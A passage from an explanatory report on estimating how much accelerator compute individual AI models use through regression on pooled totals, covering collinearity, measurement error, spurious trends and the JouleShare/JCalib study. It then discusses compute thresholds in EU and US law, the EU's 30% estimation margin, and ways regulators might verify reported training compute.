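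Engineers have long done this for ordinary servers. *Evaluating approaches to resource demand estimation*, a survey that tests seven methods, explains that direct measurement isn't feasible in most realistic systems, so researchers have proposed statistical estimates from coarse monitoring data. One early version went into a commercial IBM product. In *Dynamic Estimation of CPU Demand of Web Traffic*, Pacifici, Segmuller and colleagues (2006) estimated how much processor work each kind of web request needed, using only the machines' overall load and the number of requests of each kind. They tested their method on artificial traffic whose actual processor use they had measured separately, so their results show how far off such estimates can be.

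### The equation

For each day t, the analyst writes:

hours on day t = f + Σ (cₘ · Tₘ,ₜ) + eₜ

Here f is the fixed part, the hours the pool uses regardless of traffic. Tₘ,ₜ is the number of tokens, in millions, that model m processed on day t, and cₘ is the number of accelerator-hours the model uses per million tokens. The error, eₜ, is the part of the day's hours that the other terms don't account for. Least squares, the standard fitting method, gives the values of f and cₘ that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Model m's share of the day's hours is then cₘ · Tₘ,ₜ. The fixed part doesn't belong to any one model, so dividing it requires a separate rule, as with idle power.

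The analyst needs at least as many days of data as there are unknowns. Ten models give eleven unknowns, or 21 if input and output tokens have separate coefficients. Extra days help average out the errors.

The equation assumes that each model uses the same amount of compute per million tokens every day, that the fixed part stays constant, and that no other factor affecting the total varies with the traffic. A real service is unlikely to meet all of these conditions for long.

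### Three days with more than one answer

In a hypothetical example, a pool serves models A and B for three days. Its fixed part is 100 hours a day.

| Day | A's tokens (millions) | B's tokens (millions) | Total accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 220 |
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 340 |
| 3 | 90 | 30 | 460 |

Each of the following pairs of costs reproduces all three totals exactly:

| Hours per million tokens (A, B) | A's share on day 2 | B's share on day 2 | Predicted total for a day with 30 million tokens each |
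|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6 | 120 hours | 120 hours | 340 hours |
| 3, 3 | 180 hours | 60 hours | 280 hours |
| 4, 0 | 240 hours | 0 hours | 220 hours |

A always processed three times as many tokens as B, so we can infer only that three times A's compute per token plus B's equals 12. Any pair of values that satisfies this equation fits the data perfectly, including zero for A and 12 for B. A's share on day two could therefore be anything from zero to 240 hours. More days with the same three-to-one mix would not narrow this range.

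One day with a different mix would be enough to determine how many hours each model uses per million tokens. Suppose that on a fourth day each model processes 30 million tokens and the total is 340 hours. Subtracting the fixed 100 hours leaves 240 hours for 30 million tokens from each model, so the two rates must add up to 8 hours per million tokens. Only rates of 2 and 6 meet both this condition and the earlier one.

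### Traffic that rises and falls together

Real traffic is rarely exactly proportional, but it can come close. Two models with the same customers will both be busy on weekdays and quiet on holidays. Pacifici and colleagues give the example of login and logout requests, which usually occur in equal numbers. They add that traffic that barely changes over a long period causes the same problem and may be the more common case.

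When the models' traffic is nearly proportional, the regression has a single best answer, but a small error in the totals can change it greatly. Suppose the fourth day had 60 million tokens for A and 22 million for B. The true total would be 352 hours. If the recorded total were 362, about 3% too high, the best fit would be 0.33 hours per million tokens for A and 11 for B, and A's share on day two would fall from 120 hours to 20. If the recorded total were 342, A's share would rise to 220. A 10-hour error in the total for the day with 30 million tokens each would have moved A's day-two share by only 10 hours.

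Statisticians measure this sensitivity with the variance inflation factor. As Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 17* (2015) explains, the analyst predicts one model's token counts from those of all the other models, takes the R² of that prediction (the fraction of the variation it explains), and calculates:

variance inflation factor = 1 ÷ (1 − R²)

Correlation with the other models' traffic multiplies the standard error of the model's cost by the square root of this factor. With two models, R² is the square of the correlation between their token counts. A correlation of 0.95 makes standard errors 3.2 times as large, and a correlation of 0.99 makes them 7.1 times as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of days, so making up for a correlation of 0.99 would take about 50 times as many days of data.

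With three or more models, checking the correlation between each pair can miss collinearity. In an example from Carnegie Mellon University, one variable is the average of two unrelated ones. Its correlation with each is only about 0.71, but the two together determine it exactly. The same could happen with a small safety filter that reads every request to A and B, because its token count would be close to the sum of theirs.

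A common rule of thumb treats a factor above 10 as serious, but the lecture calls this folklore and reports finding no justification for it. It adds that a large factor doesn't violate any assumption of the regression. The estimates are still right on average and their wide margins of error are correct, so an analyst who reports those margins isn't misleading anyone.

The best remedy is to vary the mix of usage across models. An operator could pause one model for a few hours, move a customer's overnight jobs to a different day, or use data from the weeks around a new model's launch. Totals for separate groups of machines also help if the groups serve the models in different proportions. If none of this is possible, the analyst can report A and B together. In the three-day example, their joint share on day two is 240 hours whichever pair of coefficients is right.

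If the regression left out B, it would estimate A's compute at 4 and wrongly attribute all of B's work to A.

Another remedy, ridge regression, adds a penalty for large coefficients to the sum of squared errors, so it always produces a single answer. But the penalty may determine that answer, rather than the data. For the first three days, a very small penalty gives coefficients of 3.6 and 1.2, which would assign A 216 of the 240 hours. If the analyst first rescales the token counts to have the same spread, a common step, the coefficients are 2 and 6. These match the true values only by coincidence, because after rescaling, the method splits the hours equally between any two models whose traffic is exactly proportional, regardless of how much compute each uses per token.

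### Errors in the token counts

Random errors in the recorded token counts bias each model's estimated hours per token towards zero, because they add variation to the counts that has no effect on the hours. Random errors in the recorded hours make the estimates less precise but don't bias them.

With one model, the estimated cost is on average the true cost multiplied by:

variance of the true counts ÷ (variance of the true counts + variance of the errors)

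Suppose a model uses 2 hours of compute per million tokens and averages 60 million tokens a day, with a standard deviation of 20 million. If the errors in the daily token counts have a standard deviation of 10 million, the factor is 400 ÷ 500, or 0.8, and the regression estimates 1.6 hours per million tokens instead of 2. The model's average share falls from 120 hours a day to 96, and the regression assigns the other 24 hours to the fixed part. Collecting more days of data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 2. With several models, the regression can also assign some of those hours to another model with similar traffic and more accurate counts.

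A constant undercount is much less harmful. If the log misses 10% of a model's tokens every day, the estimated hours per token will be 11% too high, but multiplying that estimate by the logged tokens still gives the right number of hours.

Mismatched clocks are one likely source of random error. If a billing system's day ends at midnight in London and the cluster's ends at midnight in California, eight hours of traffic fall on different days in the two records. Pacifici and colleagues may have had a similar problem. They expected load readings for each program to give better estimates than readings for whole machines, but the estimates were generally no better. They didn't fully understand why, but noted that the program readings were less well synchronised with the request counts.

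The analyst should align the clocks first. Weekly totals also help, because a few misplaced hours matter less in a week than in a day, but they leave fewer data points. If the company has two separate token counts, such as one from billing and one from the serving software, the analyst can use one to correct for errors in the other. This technique, called instrumental variables, estimates compute per token from only the variation that the two counts share. It works if the errors in the two counts are unrelated, which rules out counts that come from the same faulty log.

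### Work missing from the logs

The pool's total may include work that has no token count, such as staff use, evaluations and synthetic data generation. If this work takes the same number of hours each day, it only adds to the fixed part. If it varies independently of customer traffic, it adds noise. The problem is serious if the work tends to rise or fall as a model's traffic rises, because the regression then adds hours to that model's estimated hours or subtracts them. This is called omitted-variable bias.

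For example, suppose serving A takes 2 accelerator-hours per million tokens, and the company also tests a sample of A's answers, which takes 1 more accelerator-hour per million tokens served. The regression will estimate 3 hours per million tokens. On a day when A serves 60 million tokens, its estimated share will be 180 hours instead of 120. An auditor might well want to attribute the tests to A, but they aren't serving compute, and the regression doesn't show that the estimate includes them.

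The bias can also be downward. If a company always gives research whatever machines its customers leave free, each additional hour of serving displaces an hour of research and total compute use never changes. The regression would then attribute no compute to any model.

The analyst should subtract the unlogged work from the total if it is measurable, or add a variable that tracks it, such as the number of evaluation jobs started each day. Pacifici and colleagues suggest discarding periods with short bursts of heavy work, such as starting and stopping servers.

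They also tried adding a constant term to the regression to capture steady background work, but they do not recommend it. The estimated constant was often wrong when the machines' load changed little over a long period. An operator can instead measure the background work directly, for instance by recording the pool's hours during a maintenance window with no customer traffic. The analyst can then put that number into the equation.

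### Costs that change with load and software

Batching lowers the energy a model uses per token as its traffic grows. In the JouleShare study (August 2026), Luo and colleagues found that serving eight requests as one batch took an average of 1,989 joules, 77% less than the 8,532 joules it took to serve them one at a time.

Fitting a straight line gives misleading shares when a model uses fewer hours of compute per token at higher volumes. Suppose a model uses 60 hours to process 20 million tokens on a quiet day and 120 hours to process 60 million on a busy one. It averages 3 hours per million tokens on the quiet day and 2 on the busy day. The line through these two points has a slope of 1.5 hours per million tokens and an intercept of 30 hours. The slope is lower than either day's average because it measures the compute used for *additional* tokens. The analyst would assign the model 90 hours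 on the busy day and treat the other 30 as fixed, although the model used all 120.

Software updates also change how much compute a model needs for the same work. If an update halves that amount in the middle of the data, the regression will estimate an average of the old and new values, which is wrong for both periods. Pacifici and colleagues dealt with such changes by giving older data less weight, which fell by half after a set number of measurements. Their tests show that this method can adjust slowly. After they raised the true compute needed for the most common kind of request from 5 units to 39, the error in the processor power assigned to those requests reached 1,147 megahertz over the next half hour, when all requests together were using about 1,720. In the following 90 minutes, the error was still as high as 292 megahertz.

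Reducing the weight of old data faster makes the estimates respond sooner to changes, but leaves less data for each estimate. A system with 16 kinds of request needs a half-life of at least 11 measurement periods just to have enough data to estimate the unknowns, according to the researchers' formula. In a daily regression on 16 models, data from just before an update would therefore still have at least half its weight 11 days later.

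If the operator records update dates, it is better to fit the periods before and after each update separately. To account for batch size, the analyst can compare only days with similar traffic, or let the compute per token depend on the average batch size. Estimating compute per token separately for input and output also helps when the mix of tasks changes. But each addition brings more unknowns, and input and output tokens often rise and fall together, so fixing this problem can make the first one worse.

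### Growth that everything shares

In a growing company, the pool's daily hours and most models' daily tokens rise over time. A regression can find a strong relationship between two such series even if neither affects the other.

Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, showed this with random numbers. They generated pairs of unrelated series, each 50 values long, in which every value was the previous one plus a random step. A standard test should find a relationship in about 5% of such pairs, but it found one in about three-quarters. When they used five unrelated series to explain a sixth, the test found a relationship 96% of the time, and the average R² was 0.59.

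The same thing could happen with a model that takes almost no machine time. If its token count happened to rise over the same months as the pool's total, the regression could assign it thousands of hours that other models used. The usual margins of error would not reveal the mistake, because they are far too narrow for data like this. In Granger and Newbold's first experiment, a coefficient would have needed to be 11.2 times its calculated standard error to count as significant, instead of the usual 2.

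Their main remedy is to use changes instead of levels:

change in hours = Σ (cₘ · change in model m's tokens) + change in error

If the model uses machine time, the hours should rise and fall with its traffic from day to day, not merely drift upwards with it over several months. In the simulations, using daily changes rather than levels in the regression cut the rate of false findings for five unrelated series from 96% to 6%. Taking changes cancels out the fixed part of the hours, so the analyst has to estimate that part separately.

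Using daily changes makes errors in the token counts matter more, because traffic usually changes much less from one day to the next than over several months. The same errors are then larger relative to the changes in traffic, and they pull the estimated coefficients further towards zero. Using changes also doesn't help when the models' traffic is proportional. In the three-day example, A's tokens rise by 30 million each day and B's by 10 million, the same three-to-one ratio as before.

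Granger and Newbold say that no single rule suits all data, and suggest fitting both levels and changes and interpreting the results together. If A's coefficient is 2 by one method and 5 by the other, the analyst should find out why before publishing either. Granger (2018) adds in *Spurious Regressions* that an error-correction model, which combines short-term changes with a long-term relationship between the levels, will solve the problem in some cases.

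### Reserved capacity that does not follow use

If the recorded hours are reserved hours from a bill, they don't change with use. For a company that reserves 1,000 GPUs, the regression would put all 24,000 GPU-hours a day in the fixed part and attribute none to any model.

This result is obviously wrong, but the error is harder to notice when the company increases its reservation over time. Suppose it reserves 1,200 GPUs the next month, or 28,800 GPU-hours a day, and average traffic rises from 6 billion tokens a day to 8 billion. The estimate would be about 2.4 GPU-hours per million tokens, which looks reasonable. But it reflects how much capacity the company chose to reserve for its expected traffic. If the company had reserved 1,400 GPUs instead, the estimate would have doubled without any change in how the model ran.

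The remedy is to replace reserved hours with a measure of activity, such as the hours when the serving software had requests to process. An outsider who has only the invoices can't do this, and no statistical technique can make up for the missing activity data.

### Why a high R² does not detect these failures

People often judge a regression by its R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors ÷ sum of squared differences between each day's total and the average total)

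R² measures how well the equation fits the totals, and it equals 1 when the equation reproduces every total exactly. The purpose of the regression is to divide those totals between the models, and a high R² doesn't show that the division is correct. In the three-day example, all three pairs of coefficients have an R² of exactly 1, although one pair assigns A twice as many hours as another.

The other failures can leave R² high too. The counting errors that cut a model's estimated cost from 2 to 1.6 still allow an R² of 0.8. Unlogged tests that rise in exact proportion to A's traffic don't reduce R². Reserved capacity that the company expands as traffic grows can produce a close fit. Shared trends can also produce a high R². Granger and Newbold cite a regression of British consumer spending on two other economic series, in which R² (adjusted for the number of variables) was 0.99 for levels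 and −0.03 for changes.

R² can also be high when a straight line is the wrong shape. Using an example from Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 10* (2015), the University of Virginia Library fitted a line to data that follow a steep curve and got an R² of about 0.85. It also showed that R² can be very low when the equation is correct, if the data are noisy enough.

In IBM's tests on real machines, R² was always between 0.996 and 0.999 once the estimates had settled after each change in traffic. Yet Pacifici and colleagues describe their estimates as only roughly within a factor of two of the true values, and only for the kinds of request that used significant processor power. In one two-hour phase, requests of the second most common kind each used 3.3 units of processing, but the settled estimates ranged from 5.4 to 7.4. Requests of a rare kind each used 39 units, but the estimate was 1.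 Rare requests contributed so little to the total that even a huge error in their estimate barely affected the fit. Compute per request would be just as hard to estimate for a model with very little traffic.

A better check is to predict days that the analyst left out of the fit, especially days with an unusual mix of traffic. For the day with 30 million tokens for each model, the three pairs of per-token estimates predict 340, 280 and 220 hours, so the actual total would show which pair is right. Leaving out a day with the usual three-to-one mix would not distinguish between them. The analyst should also examine the errors in date order. If each day's error resembles the previous day's, Granger and Newbold conclude that the equation is wrong, whatever its R².

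### JouleShare: a regression trained on measured shares

An analyst who has only totals can't calculate the error in the estimated shares, because the true shares are unknown. JouleShare avoids this problem by first measuring the shares in a laboratory. It divides energy among the requests in a batch rather than accelerator-hours among models, but it is a useful test of how well regression can estimate shares from token counts.

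Luo and colleagues made 80 groups of eight requests, using four models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters and four types of task. They ran all 255 subsets of each group on a GPU, once with static batching and once with continuous batching, for 40,800 runs. They then calculated each request's Shapley value from the measurements.

They then trained a ridge regression called JCalib to predict each request's share of its batch's energy. Its inputs all come from token counts. They include each request's input, output and total tokens, the logarithms of these numbers, and how they compare with the rest of the batch. To get the final charges, JCalib sets any negative prediction to zero and rescales the rest to add up to the batch's measured energy. This takes about 0.003 milliseconds per request.

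The researchers tested JCalib on groups that they had not used to train it, and measured error in the same way as the StepSplit study. Splitting the energy by tokens had a mean error of 44.0% with static batching and 45.8% with continuous batching. JCalib's errors were 11.6% and 17.7%. JCalib was also more accurate than dividing the energy in proportion to what each request uses when it runs alone, which had errors of 16.3% and 20.7% and requires an additional run for every request.

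Much of the improvement came from treating input and output tokens separately. With static batching, JCalib's error in dividing energy for a model absent from its training data was 0.127 when it used separate token counts and 0.395 when it used only the combined count.

### Predicting shares compared with fitting totals

JCalib's results don't show that a regression on daily totals would work equally well, because the two methods learn from different data. JCalib learns from examples in which the correct share of every request is known. A regression on daily totals never has a correct share to learn from, and has to infer the shares from the way the totals change. Luo and colleagues compared the two approaches directly by fitting a simple equation to the energy of whole batches:

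batch energy ≈ a · (input tokens) + b · (output tokens)

They used the fitted values of a and b to divide each batch's energy among its requests. They also tried adding a fixed part, split equally among the requests.

| Method | Mean error, static batching | Mean error, continuous batching |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting by tokens | 0.440 | 0.458 |
| Regression on batch totals | 0.367 | 0.335 |
| Regression on batch totals, with a fixed part | 0.536 | 0.431 |
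| Regression on Shapley shares, using only input and output tokens | 0.129 | 0.199 |
| JCalib | 0.116 | 0.177 |

The second and fourth rows use the same two token counts, so the large difference between them comes from what the regression was trained to predict. Adding a fixed part made the regression on totals worse. There was too little data to estimate the fixed part well, so the regression attributed a large part of the energy to it, and splitting that energy equally among requests assigned too much to short ones.

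This comparison is somewhat unfair to the regression on totals, since each fit used only four batches and a company could use months of daily records. Pooling batches from other models reduced its errors to 0.259 and 0.275, still well above JCalib's.

JCalib has done less well in later tests. The StepSplit study, by Luo and colleagues, found errors of 8.6% to 26.6% with static batching and 8.0% to 56.0% with continuous batching. The team, which includes most of JouleShare's researchers, was promoting a newer method, but it trained JCalib on whichever set of Shapley values made it most accurate. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the later study used request lengths from commercial services, included idle power, and tested groups of up to 256 requests instead of 16.

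JCalib's errors were highest in larger groups with continuous batching. On a service with two machines and 128 requests, they were 46.8% for conversation traffic and 38.9% for AI agents. Splitting by tokens gave lower errors of 40.5% and 26.5%. Luo and colleagues explain that JCalib's inputs include the number of tokens but not how many requests share each step. Two requests with identical token counts can have very different true shares if one runs at a busy time and the other runs almost alone.

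A regression on daily totals has the same gap in its data, since a day's token count doesn't show whether requests arrived together or hours apart. The regression also has to compare different models, which JCalib's tests did not cover because every batch ran on a single model.

A company could use JouleShare's main idea to measure some true shares for its own models. Two models would need only three test runs at known traffic levels: A alone, B alone, and both together. Covering every combination of ten models would take 1,023 runs. But separate models share little except idle and spare capacity, so running each of the ten alone at a few traffic levels would probably give better estimates of each model's compute use than months of daily totals.

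## Whether the estimates are reliable enough for legal thresholds

Every method of attributing compute leaves some error. A law with a compute threshold depends only on whether training the model took more than a set number of operations, so a rough estimate is good enough if the model is far from the threshold. If the model is close to it, a modest error can determine whether the developer has to notify a regulator and assess the model's risks.

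### The thresholds in December 2026

| Rule | Training compute | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10²³ FLOP | The Commission normally treats the model as general-purpose | Not binding |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk | Applies since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | The model counts as a frontier model | In force since January 2026 |
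| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | The model counts as a frontier model | Signed in December 2025, to take effect in January 2027 |
| Anthropic's recommendation for the United States | 10²⁵ FLOP | Large developers' models would come under federal safety rules | Proposal |

The two EU figures have different legal weight. The 10²⁵ FLOP figure is in the Act, while the 10²³ figure is only in the guidelines, where the European Commission calls it an indicative criterion. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech exceeds the lower figure but is not general-purpose.

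Exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP does not by itself determine a model's legal status. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, although the developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The EU appears not to have revised the 10²⁵ figure, despite pressure to raise it. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, without amending the AI Act, and planned to brief member states in September 2025. It still had not committed to an update in April 2026, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*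 (Bertuzzi, 2026). The amendments that took effect in July 2026 did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (Mondaq, 2026). *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a September paper on regulating AI models in use, still lists 10²⁵ as the figure in force.

In the United States, Anthropic wants a lower threshold. It supported SB 53 with 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, defended the change in posts on X on 4 December, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and clarified in a later post that this includes post-training.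 Vladimir Nesov, who links to and quotes the original post in a comment on backslashN's page, notes that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10²⁶ FLOP.

If Anthropic counts compute the way SB 53 does, most of its 2026 models are therefore not frontier models under California law.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the lower figure on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that 10²⁵ FLOPs is about a hundredth of the compute used for leading models, so the rules would apply to developers of much less capable systems. Large companies could afford compliance more easily than small ones.

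Small companies could reach 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, that takes about 7 million H100-hours, which would cost $14 million at $2 per hour. But Anthropic's recommendation covers only large developers, so a law based on it might not cover small companies, depending on how it defines "large". SB 53 already applies many of its duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a similar condition in a federal law would exempt most start-ups. The comparison with leading models is also weaker if some of them took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, because those models would be within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold, not a factor of a hundred.

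### What the EU's 30% margin allows

The European Commission lets developers estimate training compute by any method, as long as their best judgement is that the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If a developer reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true total could therefore be anywhere from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For any reported figure between 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true total could be on either side of the 10²⁵ threshold.

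The guidelines deal with this by applying the threshold to the estimate itself. Developers must estimate the model's training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. Otherwise, they only have to keep monitoring the model's compute and notify the Commission if the total reaches the threshold or they learn that it will. A developer with an estimate of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP does not have to notify the Commission at that point, even though its model's actual compute might be above the threshold.

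A developer that wants to avoid notification can take advantage of this. If a model took 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an estimate of 9.7 × 10²⁴ is still within the margin, and the developer might reach it just by assuming the lowest plausible utilisation. The developer would be breaking the guidelines if it believed a higher figure, but a regulator would have trouble proving that it did. The main safeguard is that developers are expected to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

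The notification must give the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With a 30% margin, the actual compute could be anywhere from 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the second digit adds little information about the model. It is still useful to a regulator who wants to repeat the developer's calculation.

Developers with good records can probably keep the error in their estimates within 30%. The two formulas' results for EngGPT2's pre-training differed by less than 30%, but Thomson's total is probably about twice the true figure.

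### The chance that a model is over the line

The 30% margin gives a range but not a probability. To get one, an analyst can assume that errors are proportional, so that an estimate is as likely to be twice the true figure as half of it. If the logarithm of the error follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then:

chance of being over = Φ(ln(estimate ÷ threshold) ÷ σ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For an estimate of 8 × 10²⁴ and a threshold of 10²⁵, the ratio is 0.8, and ln(0.8) is −0.22. Dividing by a σ of 0.3 gives −0.74, and Φ(−0.74) is 23%.

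A σ of 0.3 means the true figure is within 30% of the estimate about seven times in ten, which might be the accuracy of estimates by a developer with reasonable records. A σ of 0.7 is close to Epoch AI's "Confident" grade for outside estimates, where the 90% interval runs from a third of the estimate to three times the estimate.

| Estimate | Chance of being over 10²⁵ if σ = 0.3 | Chance if σ = 0.7 |
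|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Under 0.1% | 2% |
| 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1% | 16% |
| 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 23% | 37% |
| 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 73% | 60% |
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 99% | 84% |

If a model's training compute is half or twice the threshold, its developer can be nearly certain whether it exceeds the threshold, but an outsider can't. An outsider would need an estimate of about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to be 99% sure that a model exceeds it.

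The European Commission doesn't specify how often an estimate has to fall within its margin. If it means nine times in ten, σ would be about 0.18, and the chance for the model at 8 × 10²⁴ would fall to 11%.

The formula also leaves out anything else the analyst knows. A developer that wants to avoid the EU's duties might plan its training to finish at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An outsider who knew about the plan should put less weight on an estimate of 1.2 × 10²⁵.

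### Errors that move every estimate

Random errors matter only for models near the threshold. In a hypothetical example, 100 developers each train a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If their errors are random, with a σ of 0.3, about four of them will report more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If each model had taken 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost certainly none of the developers would report more than 10²⁵.

All 100 developers could also make the same mistake. Their true utilisation might be 40%, for example, but they copy 80% from monitoring software that measures how often the chips are busy. Every estimate would then double, so all 100 models at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would appear to have taken 1.2 × 10²⁵, as if the legal threshold had been halved from 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁴. If the developers instead used half their true utilisation, the threshold would in effect double to 2 × 10²⁵, and models between 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would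 be missed.

A disagreement about what counts as training works in much the same way, except that the size of the shift varies between models.

Random errors also tend to cancel when a regulator counts the models above the threshold, because some estimates are too high and others too low. Shared errors don't cancel, and collecting more reports won't reveal them. An analyst who suspects a shared error should correct the estimate before using the formula. With a σ of 0.3, an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP seems to give a 99% chance of being above the threshold, but if the utilisation figure was twice the true value, correcting it halves the estimate and lowers the chance to 50%.

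A regulator would probably gain more from specifying which utilisation figure to use than from reducing the 30% margin. The guidelines currently ask for "GPU utilisation", which many engineers would interpret as the wrong figure.

### Modified models and the one-third rule

Companies often modify models that another company trained. Under the guidelines, the second company normally becomes the modified model's provider, with its own legal duties, if the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The threshold is relative because the compute needed to train on a given amount of new data grows with the size of the model. The European Commission expects a modification this large to change the model significantly.

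The company therefore has to know the original developer's training compute, which is often secret. If it can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold:

| Original model | Substitute threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| Systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| General-purpose, without systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |

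The substitutes can be much stricter than the rule they replace. If a systemic-risk model took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a company that knows this figure can use up to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify the model before becoming its provider. A company that can neither find out nor estimate the figure can use only a sixth of that amount.

Whether Thomson Reuters exceeded the limit when it modified Qwen3.5-397B can depend on a missing number, the compute used to train the original model. Thomson Reuters' developers reported using 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP for their own training. That would be less than a third of the original training compute, and so within the limit, if Qwen3.5 took more than about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a model with 17 billion active parameters, as Qwen3.5 has, would take that much compute on about 14 trillion tokens. If nobody outside Alibaba, the company behind Qwen, could estimate the original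 compute, and Qwen3.5 did not count as a systemic-risk model, the limit would be 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. Thomson Reuters would then have used about 14 times the limit, and about seven times the limit even if its true figure were half what its developers reported.

The rule also combines the errors of two compute estimates. If the errors are independent, the σ for the ratio is the square root of the sum of the two squared σs. Suppose a company estimates that it used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify a model that it thinks took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The estimated ratio is a quarter. With a σ of 0.3 for the company's own compute and 0.7 for the original model's, the combined σ is 0.76, and the chance that the true ratio is over a third is 35%. If the original developer had disclosed an exact figure, the chance would be 17%.

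For now the consequences are limited, because the Commission thinks few modifications meet the criterion. If a modification does meet it, the company's duties cover only the modification, unless the original is a systemic-risk model. In that case the modified model also counts as a systemic-risk model, and the company has to notify the Commission.

### Serving compute triggers no duties

None of these thresholds depends on how much compute a developer uses to serve a model. Ansari reviewed the EU's AI Act, the revoked US Executive Order 14110 and the UK's voluntary approach, and found no obligations tied to inference. The review does not cover SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but SB 53's definition lists only the original training run and later modifications to the model. The EU imposes duties for models in use, such as continuous risk assessment, but serving compute doesn't determine which models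 they apply to.

A developer can often get better answers from the same model by using more compute to produce them, either by letting the model reason for longer or by having it write many answers and selecting the best. Ansari suggests that a capability that would need 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a system that uses more compute to answer. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but such a system could match a regulated model while staying below every threshold except the EU's 10²³.

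Ansari also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on other ways to stay under a threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing parts of existing ones. A rule that counts inherited parameters, as the EU's does, covers some of these methods. It doesn't cover extra inference, which involves no training.

A threshold for serving compute would be harder to write, because a modest model with enough users will exceed any fixed total. A law could instead limit compute per request or per day, but it would need rules for dividing the compute of shared machines among models, and companies have only begun to test such rules.

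Under current laws, the accuracy of serving estimates matters mainly where serving and training overlap. If a developer logs answers generated during reinforcement learning as serving, its training total will be too low.

### Who can check a reported figure

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

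Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives it as 29 August. Mondaq describes one set of requests about safety and security, and another asking more than 30 companies about copyright and their summaries of training data. It doesn't mention any questions about training compute.

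The Commission could use the same power to ask for job logs, active parameters and token counts, and compare the results of the two formulas. This would catch honest mistakes like Thomson's. It would be less effective against a developer that falsified its records consistently, although the fines also cover incorrect and misleading answers. Access to the model itself would help little, since evaluations measure what a model can do, which gives only a rough idea of the compute behind it.

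Cloud records come from a separate company, so they are harder for the developer to falsify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an earlier paper by Ansari, describes billing records and similar data as usable for monitoring now. It also discusses a proposal for cloud providers to total each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. But the records cover one provider at a time and don't include machines that developers own.

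Usage records also give an upper limit on training compute, but it is often too high to show that a model is below a legal threshold. In a hypothetical example, a developer reports using 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation on H100s. This takes 5.6 million GPU-hours, and the cloud provider's records match. But at full speed with 16-bit numbers, the chips could have performed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, so the records don't prove that the model is below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. They could prove it only if the developer had rented fewer than 2.8 million GPU-hours in total, or fewer than 1.4 million if it might have trained with 8-bit numbers.

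The chips could provide a more direct check. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track floating-point operations, but they were designed for debugging, and a determined operator could interfere with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes designs that are harder to tamper with. In one, small security blocks spread across the chip would reduce a usage allowance with each authorised computation. In another, a separate processor in a tamper-proof case would monitor everything going in and out of the AI chip. By one estimate, development would take 18 months to four years, and it would be another four years before enough of the chips were in use. Even then, a meter would count operations but not identify which model they were for.

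In April 2026 the same paper concluded that the EU, the United States and the UK all relied on self-reported compute and had no independent technical way to verify it. In November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute.

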